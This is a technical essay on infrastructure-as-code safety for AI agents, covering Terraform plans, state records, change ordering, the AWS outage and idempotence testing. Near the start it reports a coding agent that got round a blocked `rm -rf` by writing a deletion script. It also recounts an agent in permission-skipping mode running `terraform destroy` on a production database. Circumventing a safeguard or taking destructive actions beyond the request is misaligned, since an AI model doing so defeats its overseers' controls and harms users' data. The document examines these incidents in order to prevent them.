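Without a list of effects, a safeguard has to judge commands by their wording. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the software engineer Alexey Grigorev recounts a post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Someone had blocked the deletion command `rm -rf`, so the agent wrote a Python script that deleted the same files. A rule on a Terraform plan would catch a deletion however the agent phrased the configuration. But the rule works only if the agent has no other way to reach the cloud. An agent with Amazon credentials can bypass the plan by calling `terminate-instances` directly.

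### Unknown values and unrecorded resources

Rules can fail silently when a value is unknown. In the example plan from HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the setting for whether the new server will have a public internet address is still unknown, so it is missing from the planned values and appears only in a separate list of unknowns. A rule that rejects servers whose public-address setting is `true` finds no such setting and lets the plan pass. The rule's author also has to check the list of unknowns and either reject the plan or repeat the test after the change. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* advises confirming that the plan contains the necessary information before writing a rule.

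The known values in a Terraform plan are binding. During the apply step, the provider plans each resource again, using the real results of earlier changes. Every value known in the first plan must be the same in the second plan and in the final result, or Terraform reports an error. For historical reasons, HashiCorp exempts providers built with its original development kit from some of these errors.

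If the configuration describes an object that exists but is missing from the record, the plan will propose to create it, which may produce a duplicate or an error. In *Terraform apply fails on*, a forum thread, the user mbolek reports that Terraform kept trying to create something that already existed under the same name. He and a colleague had each been running Terraform on their own computers, with separate records. According to HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise*, the plan also proposes to create existing resources again if the provider isn't allowed to read them. A team that restricts an agent's access should therefore make sure the agent can still read everything in the record.

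In large systems, reading every resource takes too long, so many users skip this step with `-refresh=false`. Terraform then compares the configuration with the values in the record, and the plan misses anything that has changed in the cloud since the record was last updated.

A valid plan may also fail during execution. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a configuration that names an outdated disk image. A program that checks only the text accepts the configuration, but the cloud rejects it when Terraform tries to create the server. Terraform's plan often doesn't reveal such errors either, because planning doesn't test whether the cloud would accept the request to create the server.

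### When the system changes after the plan

Other people may change the system between the plan and its execution. If someone reviews the output of `terraform plan` and then runs plain `terraform apply`, Terraform makes a new plan, which may differ from the one reviewed. It shows the new plan and, unless run with `-auto-approve`, asks for approval before applying it. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* calls an unsaved plan speculative and advises users to check the final plan again before applying it.

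A saved plan closes this gap, because Terraform carries out only the changes in the file. Terraform also rejects a file that no longer matches the record, as the user apparentlymart explains in a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Each record has a lineage, an identifier that stays the same for as long as the record exists, and a serial number that rises with every new version. Terraform copies both into the plan and stops if either differs from the record's when someone applies the plan.

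This check compares records, so it misses changes that were never recorded. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion of an empty database on Monday, a colleague fills it with orders on Tuesday, and the agent applies the saved plan on Wednesday. The serial number hasn't changed, so Terraform deletes the database along with the orders. Shortening the time between plan and execution reduces this risk.

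Saved plans need protection because they contain passwords and other secrets in plain text, even those that Terraform hides on the screen. A team that sends its plans to an outside AI service for review would also send those secrets.

### The DataTalks.Club database

On February 26, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev, who founded the community and teaches Terraform in its courses, wrote a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

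He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud. Terraform already managed the course platform, and he added the new site to the same configuration to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate.

At about 10 p.m. he started the deployment on a new computer. He thought the state record was in shared storage, but it was a local file on his old computer. Terraform found no record, so the plan was to create everything again. In the later interview he recalled that the plan listed about a hundred resources, when he had expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission, and it was already applying the plan when he saw the number. He stopped it, but by then it had created some duplicates.

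Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he packed the Terraform folder on the old computer, including its state record, into an archive and copied it over. He pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that the older state record had replaced the current one. The older record listed the entire course platform.

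The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, saying this would be cleaner and simpler than deleting the resources through Amazon's tool. That seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it go ahead. According to HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, the command deletes everything in the state record. Normally it prints a plan and waits for the user to type "yes", but in his timeline Grigorev attributes the loss to an auto-approved command. By about 11 p.m. the database was gone, along with the network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application.

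Amazon had deleted the nightly snapshots together with the database. Around midnight Grigorev bought a more expensive support contract, which added about 10% to his bill. Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The table of students' answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing record led to the deletion but did not cause it alone, and several checks could have prevented it.

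The first plan already showed that something was wrong. A limit of, say, twenty new resources would have stopped it, and so would a pause between plan and execution, because Grigorev recognized the problem as soon as he saw the list. A rule against deleting databases would have allowed the plan, because it only created resources. If the record had been in shared storage, as he believed, the plan would have contained only the few new resources, and he would have had no duplicates to clean up.

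During the cleanup, `terraform destroy` would have been a reasonable choice before the agent unpacked the archive, because the record on the new computer should have listed only what the interrupted run had created. If the agent had saved a destroy plan at that point, Terraform would have refused to apply it after the record was swapped, because the two records had different lineages.

A plan made after the swap would have matched the record, so Terraform would have accepted it. But it would have listed the database among the deletions, so the Rego rule above would have rejected it. Amazon's deletion protection would also have blocked the deletion. Comparing the actual state with the desired state afterwards would not have revealed the loss, because a destroy command's desired state is that nothing in the record exists. Grigorev discovered the loss by opening the course website.

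Even a careful reader of the destroy plan could have missed that the backups would be deleted too. The automatic snapshots belonged to the database and were not separate resources, so the plan would not have listed them separately. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program restores the latest one to a new database and runs a query to confirm that it works.

The incident also suggests that being able to produce a plan does not by itself make a declarative tool safer. By Grigorev's account, the agent's one-by-one deletions did no damage, while a single Terraform command removed the whole platform. Right after the incident, he stopped letting agents run Terraform. They generate a plan, and he reviews it and runs the commands himself. In the interview, he argued that an agent should have no access to production at all, because a capable model can find a way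 around a blocked command. He moved the new site to its own Terraform project but kept it in the same Amazon account, since a second account seemed too much work for one person.

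## Carrying out the change: order, intermediate states and other writers

A Terraform plan lists changes but not the order in which Terraform will make them. While Terraform applies them, the system passes through states that neither the old nor the new configuration describes, and other people and programs may be changing the same resources.

### From plan to steps

Terraform works out the order of changes from a dependency graph. According to HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph*, each resource becomes a node, and a reference from one resource to another becomes an edge. For example, if a server's block refers to a subnet, the server depends on the subnet. Users can add more edges with the `depends_on` setting. Terraform checks that the graph has no cycles, then starts on each node once everything it depends on is finished. By default, it works on up to ten nodes at once.

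Suppose a configuration describes a network, a subnet (a range of addresses within the network), a server, a DNS record that lets people reach the server by name, and a firewall rule that blocks connections from the internet to the server's database port. In this graph, each arrow points to what a resource needs:

```
DNS record     ->  server  ->  subnet  ->  network
firewall rule  ------------------------->  network
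```

Terraform creates the network first, then the subnet and the firewall rule in parallel. It starts creating the server once the subnet exists, and adds the DNS record once the server has an address. To remove everything, it follows the dependencies in reverse and deletes the network last.

Working in parallel saves time. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Apply Terraform configuration*, Terraform creates three servers at the same time. They take 33, 43 and 53 seconds, so the user waits 53 seconds instead of 129.

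If a change, such as a different disk image, requires a new server, Terraform splits the server's node into one that destroys the old server and one that creates the new one. By default, it destroys the old server, creates the new one and then updates the DNS record. In the tutorial, destroying a server takes 40 seconds and creating its replacement takes another 42, so a website on that server would be down for over a minute. With the setting `create_before_destroy`, Terraform creates the new server, updates the DNS record and only then destroys the old server. HashiCorp leaves this setting off by default because many kinds of object need a unique name, and the old and new objects would exist at the same time for a while.

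The setting also spreads to everything the resource depends on. Suppose the server has it, the subnet doesn't, and both need replacing. Terraform would have to meet four conditions:

- create the new server before destroying the old server, because of the setting
- destroy the old server before the old subnet, because the server uses the subnet
- destroy the old subnet before creating the new subnet, because that is the default
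- create the new subnet before the new server, because the server needs it

These conditions are circular, so no order satisfies them all. According to HashiCorp's developer notes, Terraform resolves this by also creating the new subnet before destroying the old one. That can fail because a cloud may refuse to create two subnets with the same addresses in one network. An agent that adds one line to avoid downtime for a server can therefore also change how Terraform replaces the server's subnet.

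### When a run stops halfway

When a run fails partway through, Terraform saves the changes it has already made in the state record, reports the error and stops, without undoing those changes. The tutorial has the user cause such a failure by saving a plan to upload a file to a storage bucket, deleting the bucket by hand and then applying the plan. When the user runs Terraform again, it detects that the bucket is gone, and the new plan creates both the bucket and the file. The second run makes the declaration true again, but anything else that was in the old bucket is lost.

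The order of a replacement determines what a failure leaves behind. If the cloud has no capacity for the new server, the default order leaves no server, while `create_before_destroy` leaves the old one running. With `create_before_destroy`, however, Terraform may create the new object and then fail to delete the old one. IBM's *How to handle issues due to create_before_destroy and "deposed object"* describes one such leftover, part of a load balancer that couldn't be deleted because another component was still using it. Terraform keeps the leftover in its record and proposes to delete it in later plans, but a check of only the resources in the configuration would miss it.

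Terraform can also run a script, a form of embedded command, on a server it has just created. According to HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle*, if the script fails, Terraform marks the server as tainted and destroys it at the next run. This is reasonable, since the script may have left the server partly configured. But an agent that reacts to the error by rerunning Terraform with automatic approval will destroy a server that nobody asked it to destroy.

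### The declaration constrains the end and not the path

The predicate D tests the final state, and the frame condition F compares it with the first. Neither applies to the states in between. To require that the server never exists without its firewall rule, one needs another condition, I, that holds throughout:

```
I(s):  if the server exists in s, the firewall rule exists in s

For every state s that the system passes through, I(s) is true.
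```

The five-resource graph doesn't enforce I, because no arrow connects the server and the firewall rule. The rule will usually be ready first, since servers take longer to create. But if the cloud rejects the rule because of a mistake in its address range, Terraform skips only the resources that depend on the rule. None do, so it still creates the server and the DNS record. If the network allows any traffic that no rule blocks, the database port is then open to the internet until someone corrects the mistake.

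If each resource either exists or doesn't, the graph allows nine states, from an empty account to the finished system. Two of them violate I because the server exists without the rule, with or without its DNS record. Adding `depends_on` makes the server wait for the rule, which removes those two states and leaves the other seven.

In *Analyzing Infrastructure as Code to Prevent Intra-update Sniping Vulnerabilities*, Lepiller, Piskac and colleagues (2021) showed that an update in CloudFormation, Amazon's declarative tool, can expose data even when the old and new configurations are both secure. In their example, a small program on the web answers every request with harmless information. An update makes the program return private user data and puts a login check in front of it. The configuration's author hasn't specified which change comes first, so CloudFormation may update the program before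 it adds the check. Anyone could then read the private data for seconds or minutes. The researchers reproduced a similar case on Google's cloud. Google acknowledged the problem but replied that users are responsible for the security of their own deployments.

Another of their examples concerns storage buckets, whose names are unique across all of Amazon's customers. An update adds a bucket and a program that reads from it, but an attacker already owns a bucket with the same name. If CloudFormation connects the program before it detects the conflict, the program reads the attacker's data until CloudFormation reverses the update.

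When an update changes n resources and nothing constrains the order, the system can pass through any of 2ⁿ states, because each resource may be in its old or its new version. Häyhä, the researchers' tool, puts both versions of every resource into a single graph so that it doesn't have to examine each state separately. It then searches the graph for a route from the internet to a resource that is less protected than it should be. If the declared dependencies don't rule that route out, Häyhä recommends adding a `DependsOn` line.

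Lepiller and colleagues ran Häyhä on the update histories of 36 CloudFormation files from GitHub. Some updates changed as many as 31 resources, which would allow more than two billion states if the changes could happen in any order, but the analysis took at most a second per file. It found no vulnerabilities, as the researchers had expected, because people mostly publish templates for others to adapt and keep the files for their real systems private. The gap exists on two major clouds, but nobody has measured how often it occurs.

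### A renamed column

With data, the wrong path can do permanent damage. Many database tools let developers declare a schema, the tables and columns that should exist, and generate the commands that change the database to match. In Prisma's *Customizing migrations*, a table of user profiles has a misspelled column, `biograpy`. A developer corrects the spelling in the declared schema, and Prisma generates the first of these two commands, although the developer needs the second:

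```
ALTER TABLE "Profile" DROP COLUMN "biograpy", ADD COLUMN "biography" TEXT NOT NULL;

ALTER TABLE "Profile" RENAME COLUMN "biograpy" TO "biography";
```

Both commands produce a table with exactly the declared columns, but the first deletes the users' biographies and the second keeps them. Comparing the old and new schemas can't show which the developer meant, so Prisma advises generating a draft and correcting it by hand. In this case PostgreSQL would prevent the loss, because `NOT NULL` forbids empty values and PostgreSQL therefore rejects the first command if the table has any rows. If biographies were optional, the command would succeed and delete them all.

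Atlas, another schema tool, used to ask the user at the terminal whether a new column was a missing one renamed. An agent running Atlas non-interactively couldn't answer, so Atlas dropped the old column and its data, as Atlas' *Declarative Schema Renames* explains. The author can now write `renamed_from = "email"` next to the new column `email_address`. This line records the column's history rather than its desired state, and the engine uses it to choose how to make the change. Reviewers can also see it.

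An agent can still leave out the line. Atlas' *Migration Analyzers* describes a second safeguard, a check that fails when the generated commands would destroy data. Users can turn the failure off in a configuration file, so a team should prevent the agent from editing that file.

Even a correct rename can break a live application, because the running program still uses the column's old name. Prisma recommends renaming `bio` to `biography` in stages. Developers add the new column, make the program write to both, and copy the existing values into the new one. Then they switch the program's reads to the new column, stop its writes to the old one, and drop the old column.

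The declared schema doesn't show whether the data has been copied because, as Prisma points out, a migration that changes only data starts and ends in the same declared state. If an agent skips the copying, every comparison with the schema still succeeds, and the last stage deletes the only copy of the older biographies. A query run before the last stage could catch the mistake by counting the profiles that have a value in `bio` but none in `biography`.

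### Nix builds first and switches afterwards

Nix avoids half-finished programs and configuration by completing the new version before anyone uses it. In the example in Nix's *Profiles*, a user who has version control software installed adds the Firefox browser. A link named `default` points to `default-42-link`, which points to a directory with the user's current programs. Nix builds the new set of programs in another directory and creates `default-43-link` for it. Meanwhile, `default` still points to number 42, so a failed download or a full disk affects nothing in use. As its last step, Nix redirects `default` to number 43. Unix makes this switch completely or not at all, so a program that follows the link finds either the whole old set or the whole new one. To go back, Nix points the link at number 42 again.

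NixOS does the same for a whole machine, but Dolstra and Hemel call its upgrades only "mostly atomic" because NixOS still has to stop, start and restart services in several steps after redirecting the link. During those steps, an old web application may briefly be using a new database program. Each machine has its own link, so a hundred machines don't all switch at the same instant.

The data in `/var` has no second copy to switch to. Suppose number 43 contains a new version of an application that drops a database column when it first starts. Returning to number 42 restores the old application, which reads a column that no longer exists. Lepiller and colleagues considered the same approach for cloud systems, building a complete second infrastructure and switching to it when it is ready. They concluded that this would prevent the attacks they describe, but that it would be expensive and poorly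 suited to existing databases.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Terraform locks its state record during a run, so a second run on the same record stops with an error. The lock doesn't stop changes made through the cloud's website or by a configuration with a different record. Large systems often have several writers by design, and a conflict between two of them disrupted much of Amazon's cloud, AWS, on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) begins with DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on.

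DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which direct customers' programs to its load balancers. One program, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan. What Amazon calls a plan is a desired state: a set of load balancers for each of the service's addresses, and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the DNS Enactor, changes the real DNS records to match. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate data centers, so that the failure of one doesn't stop the updates. Shortly before midnight, Pacific time, the following happened:

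1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began to update the addresses. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied the newest to every address, then started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
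4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every IP address from the record.

From 11:48 p.m., programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address in the region found nothing. Deleting the active plan had left the automation in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so it could not repair the empty record. Engineers traced the problem to DNS at 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. But a system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and collapsed under the load of reconnecting, and new virtual machines did not launch normally until 1:50 p.m. Amazon turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect.

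The first Enactor's check was out of date by the time it wrote the old plan. The same can happen when someone approves a plan on Monday and an agent applies it on Wednesday. Repeating the check as part of each write would have stopped the old plan. Reviewing the plans would probably not have helped, because the old plan was valid when it was made. The outage also shows a limit to the argument from Google's engineers that a loop of comparing and correcting recovers well from failures. The loop must still be able to act on what it observes, and here a damaged internal record prevented that.

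### Making a controller's update atomic

Kubernetes guards against part of this problem. An update can include the version number of the object it was based on, and the cluster rejects the update if the object has changed since. But a controller often reads several objects to decide what to do, then changes several others, and checking the version of one object doesn't detect changes to the rest.

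*Garen* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies 51 bugs of this kind in Kubernetes controllers. FriendliAI, the company that published the work, illustrates three patterns in its post *Rethinking AI Inference Kubernetes Cluster Consistency with Atomic State Reconciliation* (2026). In one, a controller reads an outdated value for the desired number of copies and shuts down copies that should keep running. In another, a scheduler misses a change to the minimum number of containers a job needs and schedules the job incorrectly. In the third, a controller crashes between two updates that belong together. The bugs caused outages and data loss, among other damage. Many remain unfixed, and maintainers often rejected proposed fixes because the changes would have broken existing software or slowed it down.

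Garen, a system built by Kim and colleagues, makes each round of a controller's work atomic, so either all its changes take effect or none do. It splits the controller's code into small blocks and tracks which objects the blocks have used in the current round. If another program changes one of those objects in the meantime, Garen detects the conflict. It also tests the changes with Kubernetes' dry run before committing them. A translation program adapts existing controllers automatically.

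*Garen* reports that the system resolved 18 previously unresolved bugs without manual changes to the code, while adding less than 3% to response times. The overhead is low largely because the system tracks only the relevant objects. FriendliAI describes a test that replayed recorded requests at 20 times their original speed. A simpler version, which checked more objects than necessary for conflicts, increased delays by up to 1,202% because it kept restarting work over irrelevant changes. Garen's overhead in the same test was below 1%.

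Atomic updates would not resolve a disagreement about the desired state. If one user wants three copies and another wants five, a controller can carry out each request correctly, one after the other.

### Two agents and one virtual machine

Two AI agents may disagree in just this way. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which agent A is told to delete a virtual machine permanently, while agent B is told to replace it by destroying and recreating it. If B destroys the machine first, A's request fails because the machine is gone. A tries again after B has created the replacement, and deletes the new machine. If A goes first, B's request fails, and B sees that the machine is missing and creates a new one, which undoes A's work. The result depends on timing, and neither agent learns that the other exists. Declarations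 alone would not help, since no state of the cloud satisfies both "this machine is absent" and "this machine is present".

CloudWeaver, which Li and colleagues are developing, intercepts agents' requests to the cloud. It keeps a global graph of all resources, how they relate to each other, and who changed them and why. Each agent sees a local graph with only its own resources and those it shares. CloudWeaver checks each request against the agent's local graph, then works out its effects on the global one.

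Before forwarding the request, CloudWeaver locks the resources involved. To create a virtual machine, it places an exclusive lock on the new machine and weaker locks on the subnet, network and region that contain it. The weaker locks are compatible with each other, so another agent can create a second machine in the same subnet. Deleting the subnet requires an exclusive lock on it, so no agent can delete it while the machine is being created.

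CloudWeaver handles capacity limits by reserving amounts. If an account may use ten more processor cores in a region and two agents each request six, the first reservation leaves four and the second request can't proceed. Two requests for five could proceed together. CloudWeaver prepares its locks and reservations in advance but checks them against the current global graph just before sending the request. Amazon's delayed Enactor lacked this final check. If there is a conflict, CloudWeaver rejects, queues or retries the request according to a policy, and reports to the agent which resource is involved and what the other agent is trying to do.

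Li and colleagues tested CloudWeaver on Microsoft's Azure with six operations from three sessions. Two of the sessions each added a subnet to the same network, and Azure doesn't allow both additions at the same time. The third session worked on a separate network.

| Method | Time | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| All independent requests in parallel | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
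| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

CloudWeaver was 22.6% faster than running the operations one at a time, and it avoided the conflict that made one request fail in the parallel run. The test was very small, though, and retrying the failed request would probably have worked too. The test also didn't include the scenario with the two agents and the virtual machine. In that scenario, CloudWeaver could make each agent aware of the other, but someone would still have to decide whether the machine should exist.

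Teams that keep one shared declaration under version control can often find such a disagreement earlier. If agent A deletes the machine's block from a Terraform configuration and agent B edits a property inside that block, Git reports a conflict when someone tries to merge the second change. Neither agent has changed anything in the cloud at that point, and a person can read both versions and choose.

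## Running it again: idempotence and convergence as tests

Applying a declaration to a system that already matches it should change nothing. Anyone can check this by running the tool twice, even without understanding the declaration, so it is one of the easiest ways to test an agent's work. It also catches real mistakes, because some configurations make changes on every run and others fail on the second.

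### Two definitions

Let f be one run of a script or an engine. It takes the system from state s to state f(s), so two runs in a row lead to f(f(s)). P is again the set of permitted starting states, and D is the declaration's predicate.

```
f is idempotent if, for every s in P:
    f(f(s)) = f(s), and the second run does not fail

f is convergent if, for every s in P:
    repeated runs reach a state t such that D(t) and f(t) = t
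```

A state that another run leaves unchanged, like t, is a fixed point of f. CFEngine's *Convergence and Forced Operations* describes convergence in these terms: the system should normally be at a fixed point, and if it isn't, CFEngine should return it to one.

Neither property implies the other. A script that does nothing is idempotent, and so is one that always overwrites the nginx configuration with port 9090, but neither will ever change the port to 8080, however many times it runs. Conversely, suppose a declaration calls for three copies of a container and each run starts at most one. If there are none at first, successive runs leave one copy, then two, then three, and later runs change nothing. This process is convergent but not idempotent, because the second run changes what the first one left.

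Both definitions assume that f stays the same. When a playbook asks for the latest version of a package, a run on Tuesday can change a machine that passed on Monday if a new version came out overnight.

### Nine starting states

The nginx request has few enough starting states to check them all. The package is absent or present, the configuration file `site.conf` is absent, right or wrong, and the service is stopped or running. A wrong file contains only the colleague's block for port 9090. Nginx can't run without its package, so three of the twelve combinations are impossible and nine remain. The package doesn't include `site.conf`, so installing it doesn't change the file.

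| Package | File | Service | D true after the script | D true after the declaration | Server uses the new file after the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on Debian |
| Absent | Right | Stopped | No | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Wrong | Stopped | No | Yes | Yes, except on Debian |
| Present | Absent | Stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Right | Stopped | No | Yes | Yes |
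| Present | Wrong | Stopped | No | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Absent | Running | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present | Right | Running | No | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Wrong | Running | No | Yes | No |

The script appends, so it makes D true only from the three states with no file, and a second run makes D false again. The script is therefore neither idempotent nor convergent. The declaration makes D true from all nine states, and running it again changes nothing.

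The declaration does worse in the last column. In the two starting states where nginx is already running and the file is absent or wrong, the server keeps its old settings even though every declared property holds. On Debian, where installing the package starts nginx, the same happens in two more starting states. The script restarts nginx every time, so after one run the server answers on port 8080 from all nine states, although the configuration sometimes also contains a duplicate block or the colleague's port.

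Running the declaration again doesn't show whether the running process has loaded the new settings, because neither the nine states nor D records this. A server with the old settings and one with the new settings both count as "present, right, running", so Ansible reports no changes for either.

The fix is to restart nginx, but only when necessary. According to CFEngine, a bare command to stop and start a program is not convergent. It needs a guard, a condition that lets it run only when something the program depends on has changed. Ansible's handler works this way, but Ansible normally runs handlers after the other tasks, and if one of those tasks fails, it skips the handler on that machine. On the next run the file is already right, so nothing triggers the restart, and the server keeps its old settings indefinitely. A guard that compared the server's start time with the file's modification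 time would still detect the missed restart.

A shell script can also pass the D test. If the `echo` line used `>` instead of `>>`, it would overwrite the file rather than append to it, and the script would make D true from all nine states. The script would still interrupt the server on every run.

### Idempotent parts that fail together

Most modules in tools such as Ansible and Puppet are idempotent on their own, but a sequence of idempotent steps may not be. Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar (2016), in *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts*, illustrate this with a system whose state is a single integer. Step A leaves negative numbers alone and turns every other number into 0. Step B removes any minus sign. Running either step twice in a row has the same effect as running it once. But if the system starts at −1, running A and then B gives 1, and running both again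 gives 0.

*Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) describes a Puppet configuration that copies the file `/src` to `/dst` and then deletes `/src`. Each resource would be fine alone. Together, they succeed on the first run but fail on every later one because `/src` no longer exists.

The other example requires the Go compiler to be present and the programming language Perl to be absent. On Ubuntu 14.04, Go depends on Perl, so the package manager installs Perl along with Go and removes Go along with Perl. If the author doesn't specify an order and the machine starts with Perl but not Go, the outcome depends on which requirement Puppet applies first. Removing Perl and then installing Go leaves both on the machine, while installing Go and then removing Perl leaves neither.

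Specifying that Puppet must deal with Perl first makes the outcome predictable but no better. Puppet checks which packages are installed before it issues any commands. If both are there, it removes Perl, which also removes Go, and does nothing further because it has already noted that Go was present. The next run finds neither package and installs Go, which brings Perl back:

```
at the start   Perl present, Go present
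after run 1    Perl absent,  Go absent
after run 2    Perl present, Go present
after run 3    Perl absent,  Go absent
```

The machine alternates between these states forever, and none of the runs reports an error. Changing the order can't fix this, because no state of the machine satisfies the declaration. A second run reveals the contradiction because it makes changes when it should make none. Shambaugh and colleagues built a tool that can find such faults by analyzing the declaration's text without running it.

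### A third of the tested Chef configurations

In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* (2013), Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues examined how common such faults were in practice by testing 298 versions of 161 public cookbooks, which are packages of Chef configuration. Each test ran a cookbook's tasks up to some point, then started again and ran them all, as if something had interrupted the first run. The researchers' program recorded the machine's state before and after each task, including its files, packages, services, users and open ports. A task failed the test if repeating it changed the machine again or produced an error after an earlier success.

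In 3,671 test cases, 92 of the 298 cookbooks had at least one task that was not idempotent. This share, almost a third, is not an estimate for Chef as a whole, because the researchers favored popular cookbooks, deliberately included many with embedded commands, and counted a fault several times if it persisted through several versions of one cookbook. Newer versions of the most popular cookbooks had fewer faults or the same number.

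At the time, 364 of the 665 cookbooks in the public collection had at least one embedded command, and embedded commands made up almost 15% of the collection's 7,077 resources. The tests found 263 faulty tasks. Of these, 90 were embedded commands, and another 66 were tasks that managed services, often with custom commands for starting or restarting them. The rest included ordinary declarative resources for packages, files and directories, so avoiding embedded commands would not have prevented every fault.

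One cookbook sets a machine's time zone. A task writes "UTC" to a file, and the next task runs a command that replaces it with "Etc/UTC". Every run makes both changes and leaves the file with the same contents, so f(f(s)) = f(s) holds for the run as a whole. Comparing the machine's state after each run would reveal no problem, but a program watching the file would detect two changes per run.

The cookbook for the web server Tomcat had a fault that depended on where a run stopped. Task 16 of 25 copies configuration files as the user `tomcat`, unless a certain file already exists. Task 21 rewrites one of the copied files as the administrator, which changes its owner, and task 23 creates the file that task 16 checks for. After a complete run, the next run skips task 16. But if a run stops after task 21 or 22, the next run repeats task 16, which fails because `tomcat` no longer has permission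 to overwrite the file. Only two of the cookbook's 23 test cases exposed this fault, and running the whole cookbook twice would not have exposed it.

Chef itself also had a bug, which its developers confirmed. When a cookbook specified a directory for a user who didn't exist, Chef created the directory anyway and reported the missing user only on the second run.

### Checking pairs instead of every order

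Hanappi and colleagues extended these tests to Puppet, where the order of resources can vary between runs. Their main example installs the Glassfish application server. Puppet downloads an archive, unpacks it, deletes it and installs the program from the unpacked files. A second run after a successful one changes nothing.

Suppose the disk is full and the installation fails. On the next run, Puppet downloads the archive again, because Glassfish isn't installed yet. The `unzip` command finds the files from the first attempt, prompts before overwriting them, gets no answer and returns an error. Puppet then skips everything that depends on unpacking, including the installation. Even if someone frees up space, every later run will stop at the same point. Adding the option `-u` lets `unzip` update existing files without prompting. A real Glassfish module with more than 12,000 downloads had this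 fault, and nobody had reported it.

Testing every possible order quickly becomes impractical. Ten resources with no declared order can run in 3,628,800 different orders. The researchers therefore looked for a property that they could check two resources at a time. They call a resource satisfied if running it would succeed and change nothing, and define preservation as follows:

```
b preserves a if, for every state in which a is satisfied,
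a is still satisfied after b runs, whether or not b succeeds.
```

They prove that a configuration converges if each resource is idempotent and preserves every resource that could run before it. An idempotent resource is satisfied immediately after it runs successfully, and by preservation, nothing that runs later disturbs it. All the resources are therefore satisfied at the end of a successful run, so the next run changes nothing, whatever the order. For ten unordered resources, this leaves 90 ordered pairs to check for preservation.

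Hanappi and colleagues define convergence differently, requiring that after a successful run, no step of a later run changes anything, even temporarily. This rules out the time-zone cookbook and implies idempotence, which the earlier definition does not. But it places no condition on configurations that never succeed, so one that fails on every run counts as convergent.

The pairwise check would catch both Puppet examples. Deleting `/src` doesn't preserve the copy, which would now fail, and removing Perl doesn't preserve Go. The check would not catch the nginx server running with old settings, because the service resource requires only that the service be running, and writing the file doesn't stop it.

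The theorem also requires preservation in every state, but a test can try only some of them. The researchers' tool begins each test on a fresh machine, so it could miss a fault that appears only when, for example, a colleague has already edited a file. They tested 101 public Puppet modules and found five previously unreported faults. One module, for the data visualization program Kibana, downloaded the program again on every run. The tool also found all the known faults in another 11 configurations.

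More recent figures are much lower, though they measure something else. *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) covers code for Terraform, Pulumi and Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, the last two of which use general-purpose programming languages. The researchers read 3,364 corrections from open-source projects and classified seven as fixing idempotency defects and 895 as fixing configuration errors, such as a wrong port. An automatic count found idempotency defects in 0.1% of changes in open-source projects and, after rounding, 0.0% at two companies.

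These numbers count faults that someone noticed and fixed, whereas the Chef and Puppet researchers ran the code to look for them. The automatic count also includes a fix only if its description contains "idempot" or "determin", so it would miss one described as "stop downloading the archive every time". Some of the drop may still be real. Terraform and similar tools keep a record of what they have created, which prevents many accidental repetitions, and developers at the companies credited their own quality controls.

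### Applying twice in practice

To carry out the test, apply the declaration, compare or apply it again, and require zero changes:

```
terraform apply
terraform plan -detailed-exitcode    # expect exit code 0

ansible-playbook site.yml
ansible-playbook site.yml            # expect changed=0, failed=0, unreachable=0

kubectl apply -f site.yaml
kubectl diff -f site.yaml            # expect exit code 0
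```

An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, so a script or an agent's tools can check the result without reading the output. According to HashiCorp, `terraform plan` with the `-detailed-exitcode` option returns 0 if there is nothing to change, 1 if there was an error and 2 if there are changes. `kubectl diff` instead returns 1 if it found differences and a higher number if there was an error. With either command, a deployment system can reject any code other than 0.

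If the test fails, `terraform plan` and `kubectl diff` only report the differences, but the second Ansible run makes changes, so it is safer to try it on a test machine first. Check mode would avoid the changes, but it skips many embedded commands, which are among the most likely to fail the test.

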